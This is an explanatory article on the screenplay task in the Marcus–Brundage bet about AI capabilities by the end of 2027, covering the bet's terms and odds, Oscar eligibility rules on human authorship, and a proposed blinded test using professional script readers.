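# The Oscar-caliber screenplay task in the Marcus–Brundage bet on AI by the end of 2027

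## The bet and its screenplay task

The Marcus–Brundage bet is a public wager on what artificial intelligence will be able to do by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus is a scientist and author, and a prominent skeptic of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images and video. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who spent six years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left in October 2024. They published their terms on 30 December 2024 in Marcus's newsletter: ten tasks, of which AI must manage eight for Brundage to win. The eighth task on the list is to write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement. (A screenplay is the written script of a film, with its scenes, action and dialogue.)

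The ten tasks stand in for a larger question. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success on eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but roughly it means AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Shortened, the tasks are these:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
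2. Read new mainstream novels and answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the *New York Times*, with no made-up facts.
4. Pick up the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
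7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The condition about human involvement applies only to tasks 7, 8 and 9. Marcus and Brundage judge that ordinary adults could do four of the ten tasks and experts could do another two. The remaining four, including the screenplay task, are meant to challenge the most proficient humans.

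### The stakes

If AI can do eight or more of the tasks, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can do seven or fewer, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

Those are steep terms for Brundage. If p is his chance of winning, he breaks even when 2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p), which gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. Someone who was 80% confident would expect to lose $2,400 by taking his side. Marcus's side has a positive expected return for anyone who gives Marcus more than about a 9% chance of winning, so his acceptance is very weak evidence of how sure he was. Marcus and Brundage later added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

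Both men pledged to donate their sums whether they win or lose, so $22,000 goes to charity either way and the bet decides only who chooses the charity. Brundage's break-even chance of winning is still 20/22 if he would have donated his $20,000 anyway and sees no value in Marcus's choice of charity. Without the bet, he directs $20,000. With it, he directs $22,000 if he wins and nothing if he loses.

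### What the judges have to decide

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will settle the bet. The judges have broad discretion. They may consult anyone they like and take months to decide, so a verdict could come well into 2028.

Marcus and Brundage's question is whether each task is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at modest cost. They suggested $1 million of computer time and ten person-weeks of effort per task as a guide. They did not want a task to count as failed merely because nobody had tried it, for instance because it wouldn't be profitable.

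No studio needs to have filmed an AI script by the deadline, and strictly speaking no AI needs to have written a good one. Nothing in the terms stops the judges from ordering scripts in early 2028 from a system that existed in December 2027. Such a test is much easier to run for a screenplay than for a Nobel-caliber discovery, which the system could demonstrate only by making the discovery. A million dollars also buys vastly more text than the 90 to 120 pages of a typical screenplay.

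The bet limits how specialized the AI can be. Ten completely separate systems would not count, because the bet is about generality, but some tailoring to each task is fine. Marcus and Brundage used the screenplay task as an example, noting that nobody expects a human to write an Oscar-caliber script without ever having seen a movie or tried to write a script. By that reasoning, a general model that studies a library of scripts or gets some extra training on them should qualify, but a system built from scratch only for screenwriting should not. The judges have to decide the cases in between, and they may also rule on how general the successful systems are.

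Marcus and Brundage tightened some of the wording after complaints. They clarified that obituaries must meet the *New York Times* standard and added a long footnote on the mathematics task, which they softened after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to its structure. The footnote restricts the test to proofs that build on existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics, and proposes 20 papers from different areas with a required score of 20 out of 20. They did not clarify the screenplay task, which is still a single line.

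### Where the wording came from

That line began in Marcus's argument with Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. A day later, Marcus challenged him to a bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not answer, and within days Marcus published the essay *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, which contains the phrase "Oscar-caliber screenplays". Marcus has since dated Musk's guess to April 2024, which places the essay in that month too.

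The essay's first list has eleven things that ordinary people do and that Marcus doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. The second has Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, which Marcus described as things that some of the most skilled humans can do "at least occasionally". Seven of the bet's ten tasks match entries in these lists, including all three on the second. Most of the entries left out of the bet involve physical action, such as driving off-road or cleaning a stranger's house. The parties wanted to keep hardware out of the bet, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

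The film task is older still. The Next Web (2022) quoted a very similar prediction from an earlier open letter to Musk, Marcus (2022), in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which came out on 31 May 2022. (The bet's own account of its sources goes back only to 2023, which looks like a slip.)

The bet omits the essay's phrase "at least occasionally" and adds "with little or no human involvement." The addition makes the task harder. The omission leaves it unclear how often an AI would have to succeed, when even the best screenwriters don't write Oscar-caliber scripts most of the time.

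The purpose changed as well. Musk's claim was about AI smarter than any human. To beat it, Marcus needed just one piece of intellectual work that the very best people could do and AI couldn't, so he chose work at the level of the top prizes. In the bet, the same three items help to measure *general* intelligence, but most generally intelligent people will never write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. One of the first readers to comment under the bet noticed this, argued that tasks 7 to 9 verge on superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

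### How much the screenplay task matters

Brundage wins if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require Pulitzer-, Oscar- or Nobel-caliber work, so he needs at least one of those three even if AI completes all seven others. If AI completes only six of the others, he needs two of the three, and if it completes five, he needs all three.

If AI is certain to pass the seven other tasks, and each prize task has the same independent chance of success, that chance must be about 55% for Brundage to reach his break-even 91%. If AI fails one of the seven, the chance must be about 81%. If AI passes all seven but the judges reject the screenplays, the two remaining prize tasks need about 70% each. Assuming independence is generous to Brundage, because an AI that writes poor drama will probably write poor novels too. The more correlated the three results are, the less it helps him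 to have three chances.

If the judges accept a Nobel-caliber discovery, Brundage can miss both writing tasks and still win, but AI would have to pass every other task, including the obituaries and the video games. If AI succeeded on the screenplay but missed the other writing task, he could still miss one more.

The blogger Scott Alexander thought the terms too kind to Marcus. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025) that Marcus's public statements make modern AI sound like mostly hype, yet the bet asks whether it can produce Nobel-caliber science and Pulitzer-quality books. Alexander worried that AI might make the discovery, fall a little short on the book, and leave Marcus free to claim victory over the optimists. Taken literally, the example doesn't work, because Brundage loses only if AI fails at least three of the ten tasks. But the screenplay task is the obvious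 candidate for a second failure, and then one more among the other seven would be enough. So the worry is reasonable, and the screenplay task matters more than its place as one of ten tasks would suggest.

The screenplay task may also be the easiest of the three prize tasks to attempt, because a screenplay is one fairly short document that a reader can finish in an evening. The Pulitzer task calls for whole books of two kinds, and the Nobel task calls for a discovery that holds up. Whether the screenplay task is the easiest to pass depends on what "Oscar-caliber" means.

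### How the parties and forecasters see the bet

The day after the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if the number were zero. Jessica Taylor, who scores AI forecasts every year, marked this prediction correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by then, but not any four of the tasks.

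His position has changed little since. On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". He was responding to another forecast by Musk, who now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, the same deadline as the bet. Marcus did not assess the tasks individually, and he is a party to the bet, so his count is best read as a statement of how strictly he means to apply the criteria. It is hard to reconcile with Taylor's "perhaps" on the reading task, from the end of 2025.

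By contrast, in a 2025 forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* also records, Brundage expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, with very big developments before then. "Most respects" is equally consistent with him winning the bet with two tasks to spare or losing it on the three prize tasks.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, favored Marcus. With 54 of them taking part, the page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83% chance of Marcus winning and a 17% chance for Brundage. At those odds, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,260. The same page had forecasts for individual tasks with a later deadline, the start of 2030. Forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it by then, and a 90% chance that it would be able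 to do the proof-conversion task. Their doubts about Brundage winning must therefore have come from the other tasks or the earlier deadline, and probably from both.

However, forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that nearly every group had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI company leaders slightly overestimated progress. These results are a reason to rate Brundage's chances somewhat higher. How much higher is hard to say, because a general underestimate of AI progress could come mostly from coding and mathematics and have little to do with drama.

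Researchers also disagree about the pace. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to his summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Such AI would presumably pass all ten tasks, though the date is a year too late for the bet. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game store. That ability would go a long way towards the fourth task but would not help with the eighth.

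## Deciding what the words of the task require

To decide whether a screenplay is "Oscar-caliber," the judges need to know how screenplays win Oscars. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences gives two Oscars for writing, one for original screenplays and one for adaptations. Under its rules for films released in 2025, the film's makers submit the final shooting script. Members of the Writers Branch, the Academy's screenwriters, then rank up to five screenplays in each category. The top five in each become the nominees, ten scripts a year, and the Academy's whole voting membership picks the two winners.

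Writers choose the nominees, and an electorate made up mostly of actors, directors, technicians and executives chooses the winner. Since 2025, members have had to watch every nominated film in a category before voting on it in the final round, according to the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025). The writing rules don't require anyone to read a script. Every contending script has already been filmed, with the work of a cast, a director and an editor, and shown in a cinema for at least a week. A great performance can make ordinary dialogue sound better than it is, so votes for a screenplay partly reflect the quality of the film.

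An AI script that exists only on paper gets none of this help. Comparing it with a nominated script is also a tougher test than it might seem, because a shooting script is a late version, usually produced after long rounds of notes from producers, directors and actors.

### Why "caliber" can't mean eligibility

When Marcus and Brundage published the bet, the Oscar rules did not address generative AI. In April 2025, the Academy added that AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, and that voters would consider how central a human was to the creative authorship. It did not require filmmakers to disclose their use of AI, as Rottenberg noted in *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship*.

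On 1 May 2026 the Academy went further and made human authorship an explicit condition for screenplays, starting with films released in 2026, in its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). It also reserved the right to ask how filmmakers had used AI. TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* called the new language the Academy's strongest dismissal of AI contributions yet, while Bahr (2026), in *Motion Picture Academy Expands International Film Eligibility, Addresses AI*, stressed that the Academy had not banned AI. Both descriptions are fair, since a screenwriter can presumably still use AI for help, but AI can't be the author. The line between help and authorship is unclear because the clause on writing, quoted in disassociated's *Only films with human actors, writers, will be eligible for Oscar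 nomination* (2026), requires only that "the screenplay must be human-authored" and doesn't specify how much AI text is too much.

The Academy's 2026 rule change was probably smaller than the headlines suggested, and the Academy itself used the word "codify" to describe it. The previous year's rules already required an explicit screenwriting credit and excluded production companies and "entities of any kind" from the writing categories. A film that openly credited its script to a chatbot would have had trouble qualifying under those rules too.

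Under the current rules, no AI can openly win a writing Oscar, however well it writes. But the parties can't have meant "Oscar-caliber" as a test of eligibility, because they asked whether the task is technically feasible, and "caliber" refers to quality. If they had meant eligibility, the Academy's board would have settled the screenplay task on 1 May 2026, regardless of how good AI screenplays were. *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that a ruling kept the AI-made film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* out of the animated-feature race, but eligibility rulings like this are no evidence either way on the screenplay task.

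The Oscars could settle the matter in one unusual case, where someone puts a human name on an AI script, gets the film made and receives a nomination. This would break the Academy's rules, but it might be the best evidence Brundage could hope for if reliable records showed how little the named writer had done. The bet's judges would want those records to confirm that AI wrote the script, whereas the Academy now reserves the right to request the same information to confirm that a human did.

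### How good is Oscar-caliber?

John August (2025), a professional screenwriter and Academy voter, wrote about this task in *Something's Coming* a week after the bet. He admitted that he couldn't draw a precise line between "Oscar-caliber" and "pretty good" screenplays, but said he would look for a text that feels original, compelling and emotionally honest, both from beat to beat (a beat is a small unit of action or change within a scene) and across 120 satisfying pages. He added that very few humans can write one.

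August's description is the most useful explanation of the task so far, partly because it concerns the script rather than the film. It also rules out easy ways to pass, such as writing one brilliant scene or a sound plot with lifeless dialogue. Length matters for the same reason. The Academy counts anything over 40 minutes as a feature, and a page of script is roughly a minute on screen, so a 45-page script could in principle compete. Judges should still ask for a script of ordinary feature length, since holding a story together for that long is much of what makes the task hard.

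What August's description lacks is a threshold. There are at least three plausible ones.

The strictest reading of "Oscar-caliber" is **good enough to win**. "Nobel-caliber" in the next task gives this reading some support, because people don't usually speak of Nobel nominees. But winning is a poor measure of how a script compares with the other four nominees. Thousands of people who have just watched the films choose the winner. The rules allow either a plurality or a preferential count for final ballots, and in a plurality count a script could beat four rivals with just over a fifth of the votes. The winning script might well have lost in a different year, so a judge who required a script good enough to win would be holding the AI to a standard that depends heavily on the other nominees.

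**Good enough for a nomination.** On this reading, an AI script passes if it is as good as the screenplays nominated in an ordinary year. Screenwriters choose the nominees, which makes a nomination a better signal of writing quality than a win. Each year also adds ten new scripts for comparison. The reading fits ordinary usage too, since people usually call a performance Oscar-caliber if it deserves a nomination, whether or not it wins. However, nominees vary a lot in quality. In a 2024 post about what screenwriters should watch, August remarked that the Oscar-nominated films of a given year can include ones that don't hold up. The typical nominee is therefore a fairer standard than the weakest nominee of a poor year.

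The task requires more than a script that a studio would happily buy and shoot, though some people would loosely call such a script Oscar-caliber. Marcus and Brundage placed the task a class above expert-level work, and August's contrast with "pretty good" also supports the higher standard.

Nominee-level is the most defensible of these, and reasonable people on both sides could accept it before seeing any results. Agreement in advance matters because judges may be tempted to move the goalposts. In January 2025 August, a working screenwriter, was skeptical that AI would get there by the end of 2027, but he suspected that his skepticism might be partly "ego preservation and goalpost-moving." A panel of screenwriters will probably feel the same temptation in 2028.

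### One screenplay or several?

The task calls for "screenplays", in the plural. On the loosest reading, the plural is just how English describes an ability, and one excellent script would show that the AI has it. On a strict reading, the AI should produce such scripts whenever someone asks.

The wording of the other tasks counts against the strict reading. Marcus and Brundage wrote "reliably" into the tasks on novels and code, and proposed a perfect score for the mathematics task. They set no similar requirement for the screenplay task, which even the best screenwriters often fail.

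A single success could be luck. The script might owe its quality to an unusually good premise, or lean too closely on an existing film that the readers didn't know. Requiring more than one success solves most of this problem with little drawback. If the judges commission five scripts on different premises and require only one good one, a system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of passing. If they require two, its chance falls to about 8%, while a system that succeeds half the time still passes in 81% of cases. Two out of five is an arbitrary number, but something like it fits the plural in the task's wording without turning "write" into "reliably write".

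### Little or no human involvement

Somebody has to ask for a script, so the condition can't mean that humans do nothing. The useful distinction is between commissioning a script and making the decisions that make it good. A producer who only asks for a thriller set on an oil rig hasn't written any of it, but one who also works out the twist has written some of it, even if every word on the page is someone else's.

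| Step | What a human could do within the condition | What would plausibly break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ask for a feature screenplay and specify the format and length | Describe this story's scenes, characters or lines in detail |
| Premise | Supply a sentence or two, or leave the choice to the AI | Supply a developed concept with its central twist |
| Outline | Nothing | Decide the order of scenes or the ending |
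| Feedback | Tell the AI to keep revising, in words that would suit any script | Point out what is wrong with this script or how to fix it |
| Choice among drafts | Accept the draft that the AI submits | Read many drafts and pick the best |
| Rewriting | Correct the page layout | Cut scenes or change dialogue |

A short premise from the judges is desirable because it stops the AI's operators from preparing a story in advance. An adaptation is much harder to judge than an original screenplay, because an AI that adapts a fine novel takes its plot, characters and perhaps its best lines from a human author. But human adapters take the same things and still win Oscars, so it would be wrong to say that an adaptation can never count.

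The AI can get feedback by criticizing its own drafts or having a second copy of itself play the producer, because the wording restricts only help from humans. Brundage's side would have a real complaint if the AI had to work without notes, since human screenwriters get them all the time. But a human note such as "the ending doesn't work because we never believed the marriage" is substantial help, even if the person who gave it hasn't written a line of the script. Human editing should also count as involvement, even if the editor only cuts, because a skilled editor who removes fifteen slack pages may have made the difference between a decent script and a nominee.

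All this has to fit with the guideline of ten person-weeks of effort per task. At 40 hours a week, that is 400 hours, enough for a professional to write a draft alone. The condition would mean nothing if people could spend those hours on the script itself. The two terms are compatible if people spend the hours building the system, by collecting screenplays for it to study, writing general instructions about craft, setting up the cycle of drafting and revision, and testing the system. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring of this kind.

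A good way to tell preparation from authorship is to ask whether the same set-up would work unchanged for a different story. By that test, advice on how to reveal character through action is preparation, while a note that the sister should turn out to be the informer is authorship. To enforce this, the judges could have the team freeze the system before the premises are announced and ask for a log of everything humans typed afterwards.

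### Generating many drafts and keeping the best

The bet's budget makes it tempting to use best-of-n selection, which means generating n drafts and keeping only the best. If each draft has a chance p of being good enough, and the drafts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one good draft is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a system whose drafts succeed only 2% of the time would have about an 87% chance of producing a good script in 100 drafts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and at least a 95% chance in 149.

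The 87% figure generously assumes that the drafts are independent. Drafts from one model tend to have the same habits, and if the model can't write a convincing ending, the hundredth draft will have the same problem as the first. In the extreme case, the model has a 2% chance of being able to do the job at all and otherwise fails every time, so a hundred drafts are no better than one. Varying the premise and the method would help, but probably not enough to reach 87%.

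Then someone has to find the good draft. Suppose a reader approves 80% of the good drafts and 5% of the others, which would be impressive judgment at this level. If two of 100 drafts are good, the reader approves on average 1.6 good drafts and 4.9 that fall short, so only about a quarter of the approved drafts are good enough. More rounds of reading would improve the odds but take more time.

Money is much less of a constraint. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word, and a 120-page screenplay is roughly 30,000 tokens. Prices differ widely between models, so this estimate assumes a round $100 per million tokens. A single pass at a screenplay then costs $3, and $1 million pays for about 333,000 passes. A serious attempt would use far more tokens for planning, criticism and revision. If it used a hundred times as many, each finished draft would cost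 $300, and $1 million would still pay for more than 3,300 drafts.

No human team could read all 3,300 drafts within the guideline of ten person-weeks. At two hours a script, reading them would take 6,600 hours, or 165 person-weeks. Ten person-weeks would cover only 200 scripts, with no time left for building the system. If only one draft in a thousand is good enough, the same formula gives a chance of about 96% that the 3,300 drafts include at least one success, but only 18% that a random 200 of them do. The AI would therefore have to do most of the sorting itself, and do it accurately.

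The AI should probably choose which draft to submit without human help. If each draft has a 2% chance of being good, a human with perfect taste could raise the chance of a good submission to 87% by picking from a hundred. It would be strange to call that little involvement, even though the human adds no words to the script. Picking from three drafts is a much smaller contribution, since it raises the chance to no more than 6%. The AI can select among its own drafts because human writers throw away bad drafts too, and knowing which ones to throw away is part of being able to write. The cleanest rule is that the system may generate as many drafts as the budget allows but must submit one script for each premise, with no human reading the others first.

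## Testing an AI screenplay with professional readers

Marcus and Brundage suggested a test for the mathematics task but none for screenplays, so the design below is only a proposal. It uses the nominee-level standard and requires two successes out of five.

1. The AI's operators freeze the system, and from then on they log everything a human types or changes.
2. The judges announce five premises, and the system submits one complete feature script for each.
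3. The judges choose ten human comparison scripts that few people have read. Five are nominee-level, and five are ordinary professional work.
4. They recruit 30 readers who have written nominated screenplays or judged scripts at that level.
5. Each reader gets six scripts in identical formatting with no names on them: two by the AI and two from each human group.
6. The readers score the scripts without talking to one another, and the judges compare the averages.
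7. The judges publish the AI scripts, the log and the scores.

Each script gets 12 readings. Each reader reads six scripts at about two hours each, or 12 hours in total, which is a lot to ask of a busy screenwriter but not unreasonable if the work is paid.

An AI script passes if its average score at least matches the median of the five nominee-level scripts. If a system wrote exactly as well as the nominated writers, about half its scripts would pass. Its chance of at least two passes in five would be about 74%. That is lower than the 81% for five independent tries because all five AI scripts are compared with the same median.

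The scripts have to be complete so that readers can judge whether the middle drags and whether the ending resolves what the opening set up. Most existing tests use texts too short for this. In *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025), more than 20 Chinese television writers scored AI scripts for 32 separate scenes. The creative-writing samples in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) have a median length of about 2,179 tokens, roughly 7% of the length of a 120-page screenplay.

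### Choosing comparison scripts

Famous nominated scripts would make poor comparisons. A professional would recognize *Juno* within a few pages, and the AI may have been trained on it. Unproduced or unreleased scripts by nominated writers are better, provided they have never been online, but an unproduced script may have been passed over because it wasn't good enough. Scripts for finished films that haven't come out yet are probably the safest choice, if studios will lend them in confidence.

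Another possible source is the Black List, which Follows describes in *Does the Black List find talent or launch it?* Since 2005, it has asked film-industry insiders every year for their favorite unmade screenplays. According to Harvard Magazine (2016), people began to pay attention in 2008, when the Academy nominated two scripts from the 2005 list, *Juno* and *Lars and the Real Girl*. Insiders can evidently spot some nominees before anyone films them. But according to *Judgment Aggregation in Creative Production*, the voters follow no standard criteria, and nobody can observe who has seen which script. A few screenwriters outside the panel should therefore check that each candidate is nominee-level.

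The five ordinary scripts test the readers. If the readers don't score the nominee-level scripts clearly higher than these, they can't tell excellent from good, and a tie between an AI script and the nominees is weak evidence of the AI script's quality.

### What to ask the readers

A commenter under Marcus and Brundage's post proposed a simpler test, in which judges read unfamiliar books or screenplays and say which are by AI. An AI text passes if the judges group it with the award-winning human works. The Los Angeles Times' *Can you tell which script was written by AI?* gave readers a similar puzzle, mixing excerpts from unproduced scripts by Writers Guild members with scenes by GPT-4.

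Readers should first score the quality of each script, and guess whether a human or an AI wrote it only after handing in their scores. Whether they can tell the difference is the wrong test for the screenplay task, because most human scripts are nowhere near Oscar-caliber and a mediocre AI script can pass as human. A small verbal habit can also give away an excellent AI script.

The 12-point scale in *Beyond Direct Generation* is a good model for scoring the scripts. It calls 6 or 7 "acceptable", 8 "good", 9 or 10 "excellent" and 11 or 12 "exceptional", so it can distinguish among strong scripts, as this test needs to. Originality should have its own score, because a polished but derivative script could do well on an overall score alone. Follows analyzed professional readers' scores for 12,309 unproduced feature scripts and found that the overall score tracked characterization, plot and style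 most closely, and originality, hook and formatting least.

### How much professional readers agree

In Script Magazine's *Script Gods Must Die*, a screenwriter recalls entering the same script in the Nicholl, the Academy's screenwriting competition, two years in a row. It advanced the first year but didn't make it past the first round the next.

Researchers usually measure this kind of disagreement with kappa. If two readers agree on a share p of cases, and would agree on a share c by chance alone, then kappa = (p − c)/(1 − c). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

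Agreement between readers of scripts is often low. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, had five people read 45 pairs of short-drama episodes without knowing who or what wrote them. (Short dramas are fast, melodramatic series for phones.) Any two readers agreed 52% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.197). The one screenwriter among them differed from the rest, preferring the best AI version to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs, while the other four preferred the human original in 43 of their 60 judgments.

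In *R²* (2025), which compared screenplay excerpts, the highest kappa between any two evaluators was 0.44, and three pairs agreed less often than chance would predict. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures for experts who gave stories a pass or fail on separate elements of craft. Kappa was 0.66 for theme but lower for the qualities that a full-length script is supposed to test, at 0.39 for structure and pacing and 0.27 for coherence.

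Agreement was much higher in one study, *Planning Beyond Text* (2026), where five professional screenwriters reached a kappa of 0.688. Perhaps the texts they compared differed more in quality, which makes agreement easier. Readers would not have that advantage if an AI script were close in quality to a nominee-level one.

Averaging many readers' scores partly makes up for their disagreement. If r is the correlation between two readers' scores, the average of k readers has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where 1 is perfect. With r at 0.2, three readers give a reliability of 0.43, and 12 readers give 0.75. Spec Scout, a company that sells script evaluations, calls three readers the "magic number" because a fourth moves the score by only about 3%. But the change is small partly because the fourth score makes up only a quarter of the new average. If it is 12 points away from the average of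 the first three, it shifts the average by 3 points, however unreliable the readers are.

Adding cheaper, less expert readers would be a poor way to reach 12. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues compared 10 experts with 106 non-experts who rated the creativity of 205 poems, and found that the non-experts neither agreed with one another nor matched the experts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), agreement on the quality of prose was higher among 28 readers with graduate training in writing (kappa of 0.41) than among 516 other college-educated readers (0.08). When the AI text came from ordinary prompting, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the others preferred the AI's.

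Finding enough experts looks feasible. More than 500 Academy members volunteered to read scripts for the 2025–2026 Nicholl Fellowships, according to No Film School's *Last Year, the Nicholl Fellowship Changed Its Format*. They came from all 19 branches, so only some would be suitable, but the test needs just 30.

Readers should also practice with the scoring sheet. The 11 professionals who rated the samples in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* trained for eight hours. The benchmark includes only pairs where at least two of three raters agreed and the scores differed by at least a point. The bet's judges can't drop contested cases this way, because a contested script may decide the task.

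### Keeping the readers blind

People judge writing less favorably when they think AI produced it. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, alongside GPT-4's versions, and asked which better matched the style. Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped, a difference of 13.7 percentage points due to the labels alone.

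Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found the same bias across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The average drop in ratings was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and none of the researchers' attempts to reduce it worked reliably. A drop of that size would turn a score of 10 out of 12 into about 9.4, which could easily put a script below the median nominee.

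The bias against AI writing may show up more in readers' ratings than in their behavior. When the economist Martin Abel gave 654 people a short story, those who saw an AI label rated it lower than the others did, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it. The screenplay test depends on ratings, however, and these would come from screenwriters, who have more reason than most readers to resent a good AI script.

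Removing the names solves only part of the problem. People tend to distrust AI text when they believe they are reading a mix of AI and human texts, which *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) calls the "Replicant Effect". The screenplay test creates that situation. The judges could avoid it by not mentioning AI, but many screenwriters would be angry to find out later, and some would never have agreed to take part. It is better to tell them that the pile may include AI scripts and accept that some suspicion will fall on the human scripts too.

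The readers' guesses about authorship will help show whether the blinding worked, but a low score paired with a guess of "AI" is ambiguous. The reader may have disliked the script because it seemed artificial, or thought it artificial because it was bad. Readers' written reasons can help distinguish these cases.

### Why AI judges can't settle it

AI judges could read thousands of scripts, and some results are encouraging. The AI judge in *Planning Beyond Text* matched the majority verdict of the five screenwriters 90.2% of the time, but these were the same comparisons on which the screenwriters agreed with one another unusually well.

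Other studies found a weaker match between AI and human judgments. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the correlation between AI and human rankings was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the AI judge often changed the ranking. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that an AI judge's scores for novelty predicted which texts experts preferred, but its scores for whether expressions worked in context did not. Li and colleagues stopped using AI ratings of overall quality because the same script could get a 2 out of 5 on one run and a 4 on the next. AI judges are also more sensitive to labels than people are. Haverals and Martin measured a bias of 34.3 points in 13 models.

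In 2026, TheWrap tried Quilty, a commercial script-scoring tool, on four produced screenplays. *Sinners*, whose script had won the Oscar, scored 69, just below *Barbie* at 70 and the box-office flop *Christy* at 71. *Die Hard* scored lowest, at 63. Quilty's total includes commercial prospects and ease of production, so it doesn't measure only the writing. But its report on *Sinners* also listed "clunky dialogue" among the script's faults.

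The newest models may be much better at judging scripts, and the bet's judges could check by testing them on the ten human scripts. But even a good AI judge should not have a vote. The competing system may have used a similar model to choose among its own drafts, so a high score could partly reflect how well the system had learned to write what that model rates highly.

### How many scripts are enough

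Suppose the judges could arrange 60 independent pairings, each with a different AI script, nominee-level script and reader. If the AI won 30, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be 50% ± 1.96 × √(0.25/60), or about 37% to 63%. An even split would therefore be compatible with a system that loses almost two times in three. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take about 385 pairings.

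Sixty readings of the same ten AI scripts provide less information than one reading each of sixty different scripts. Suppose each AI script is paired with one human script, and six readers judge each pair. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same pair, the 60 verdicts are equivalent to only 60/(1 + 5ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, that is 30, and the interval widens to about 32% to 68%. If the readers agreed perfectly, it would be 10, with an interval of roughly 19% to 81%. Each extra reader adds less information when readers agree more, because the scripts are the real sample. Li and colleagues handled this correctly by keeping all five verdicts on an episode together when they calculated their intervals.

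A panel is unlikely to find sixty unfamiliar scripts of nominee quality, since the Academy takes six years to nominate that many. The proposed test can show whether its five AI scripts are as good as nominated ones, but five are too few to measure a system's success rate precisely. More readers would help only with the comparison of those five scripts.

### How the test could go wrong

| Problem | How it would appear in the results | What the judges could do |
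|---|---|---|
| Leaked authorship | Readers identify the AI scripts much more often than chance and cite the same giveaway | Remove the giveaway and use new readers |
| Borrowed plot | A script scores well for originality, but a search finds a close match | Have readers who know the older work score it again |
| Weak comparison scripts | Readers agree with one another but rate the "nominee-level" scripts no higher than the ordinary ones | Replace the scripts and repeat the test |
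| Hidden rewriting | The script differs from the logged output, or the system does much worse on a surprise premise | Reject the script and run the system under supervision |
| Too much disagreement | Scores for one script vary about as widely as scores for different scripts | Add readers, or declare the test inconclusive |

A realistic worry is that people will rewrite the AI's screenplay without disclosing it. In *The Results of the NFS AI vs. Human Screenwriting Challenge*, Hellerman describes entering a ten-page contest expecting to compete with AI. His opponents were two people who had used AI to brainstorm and had then rewritten its pages.

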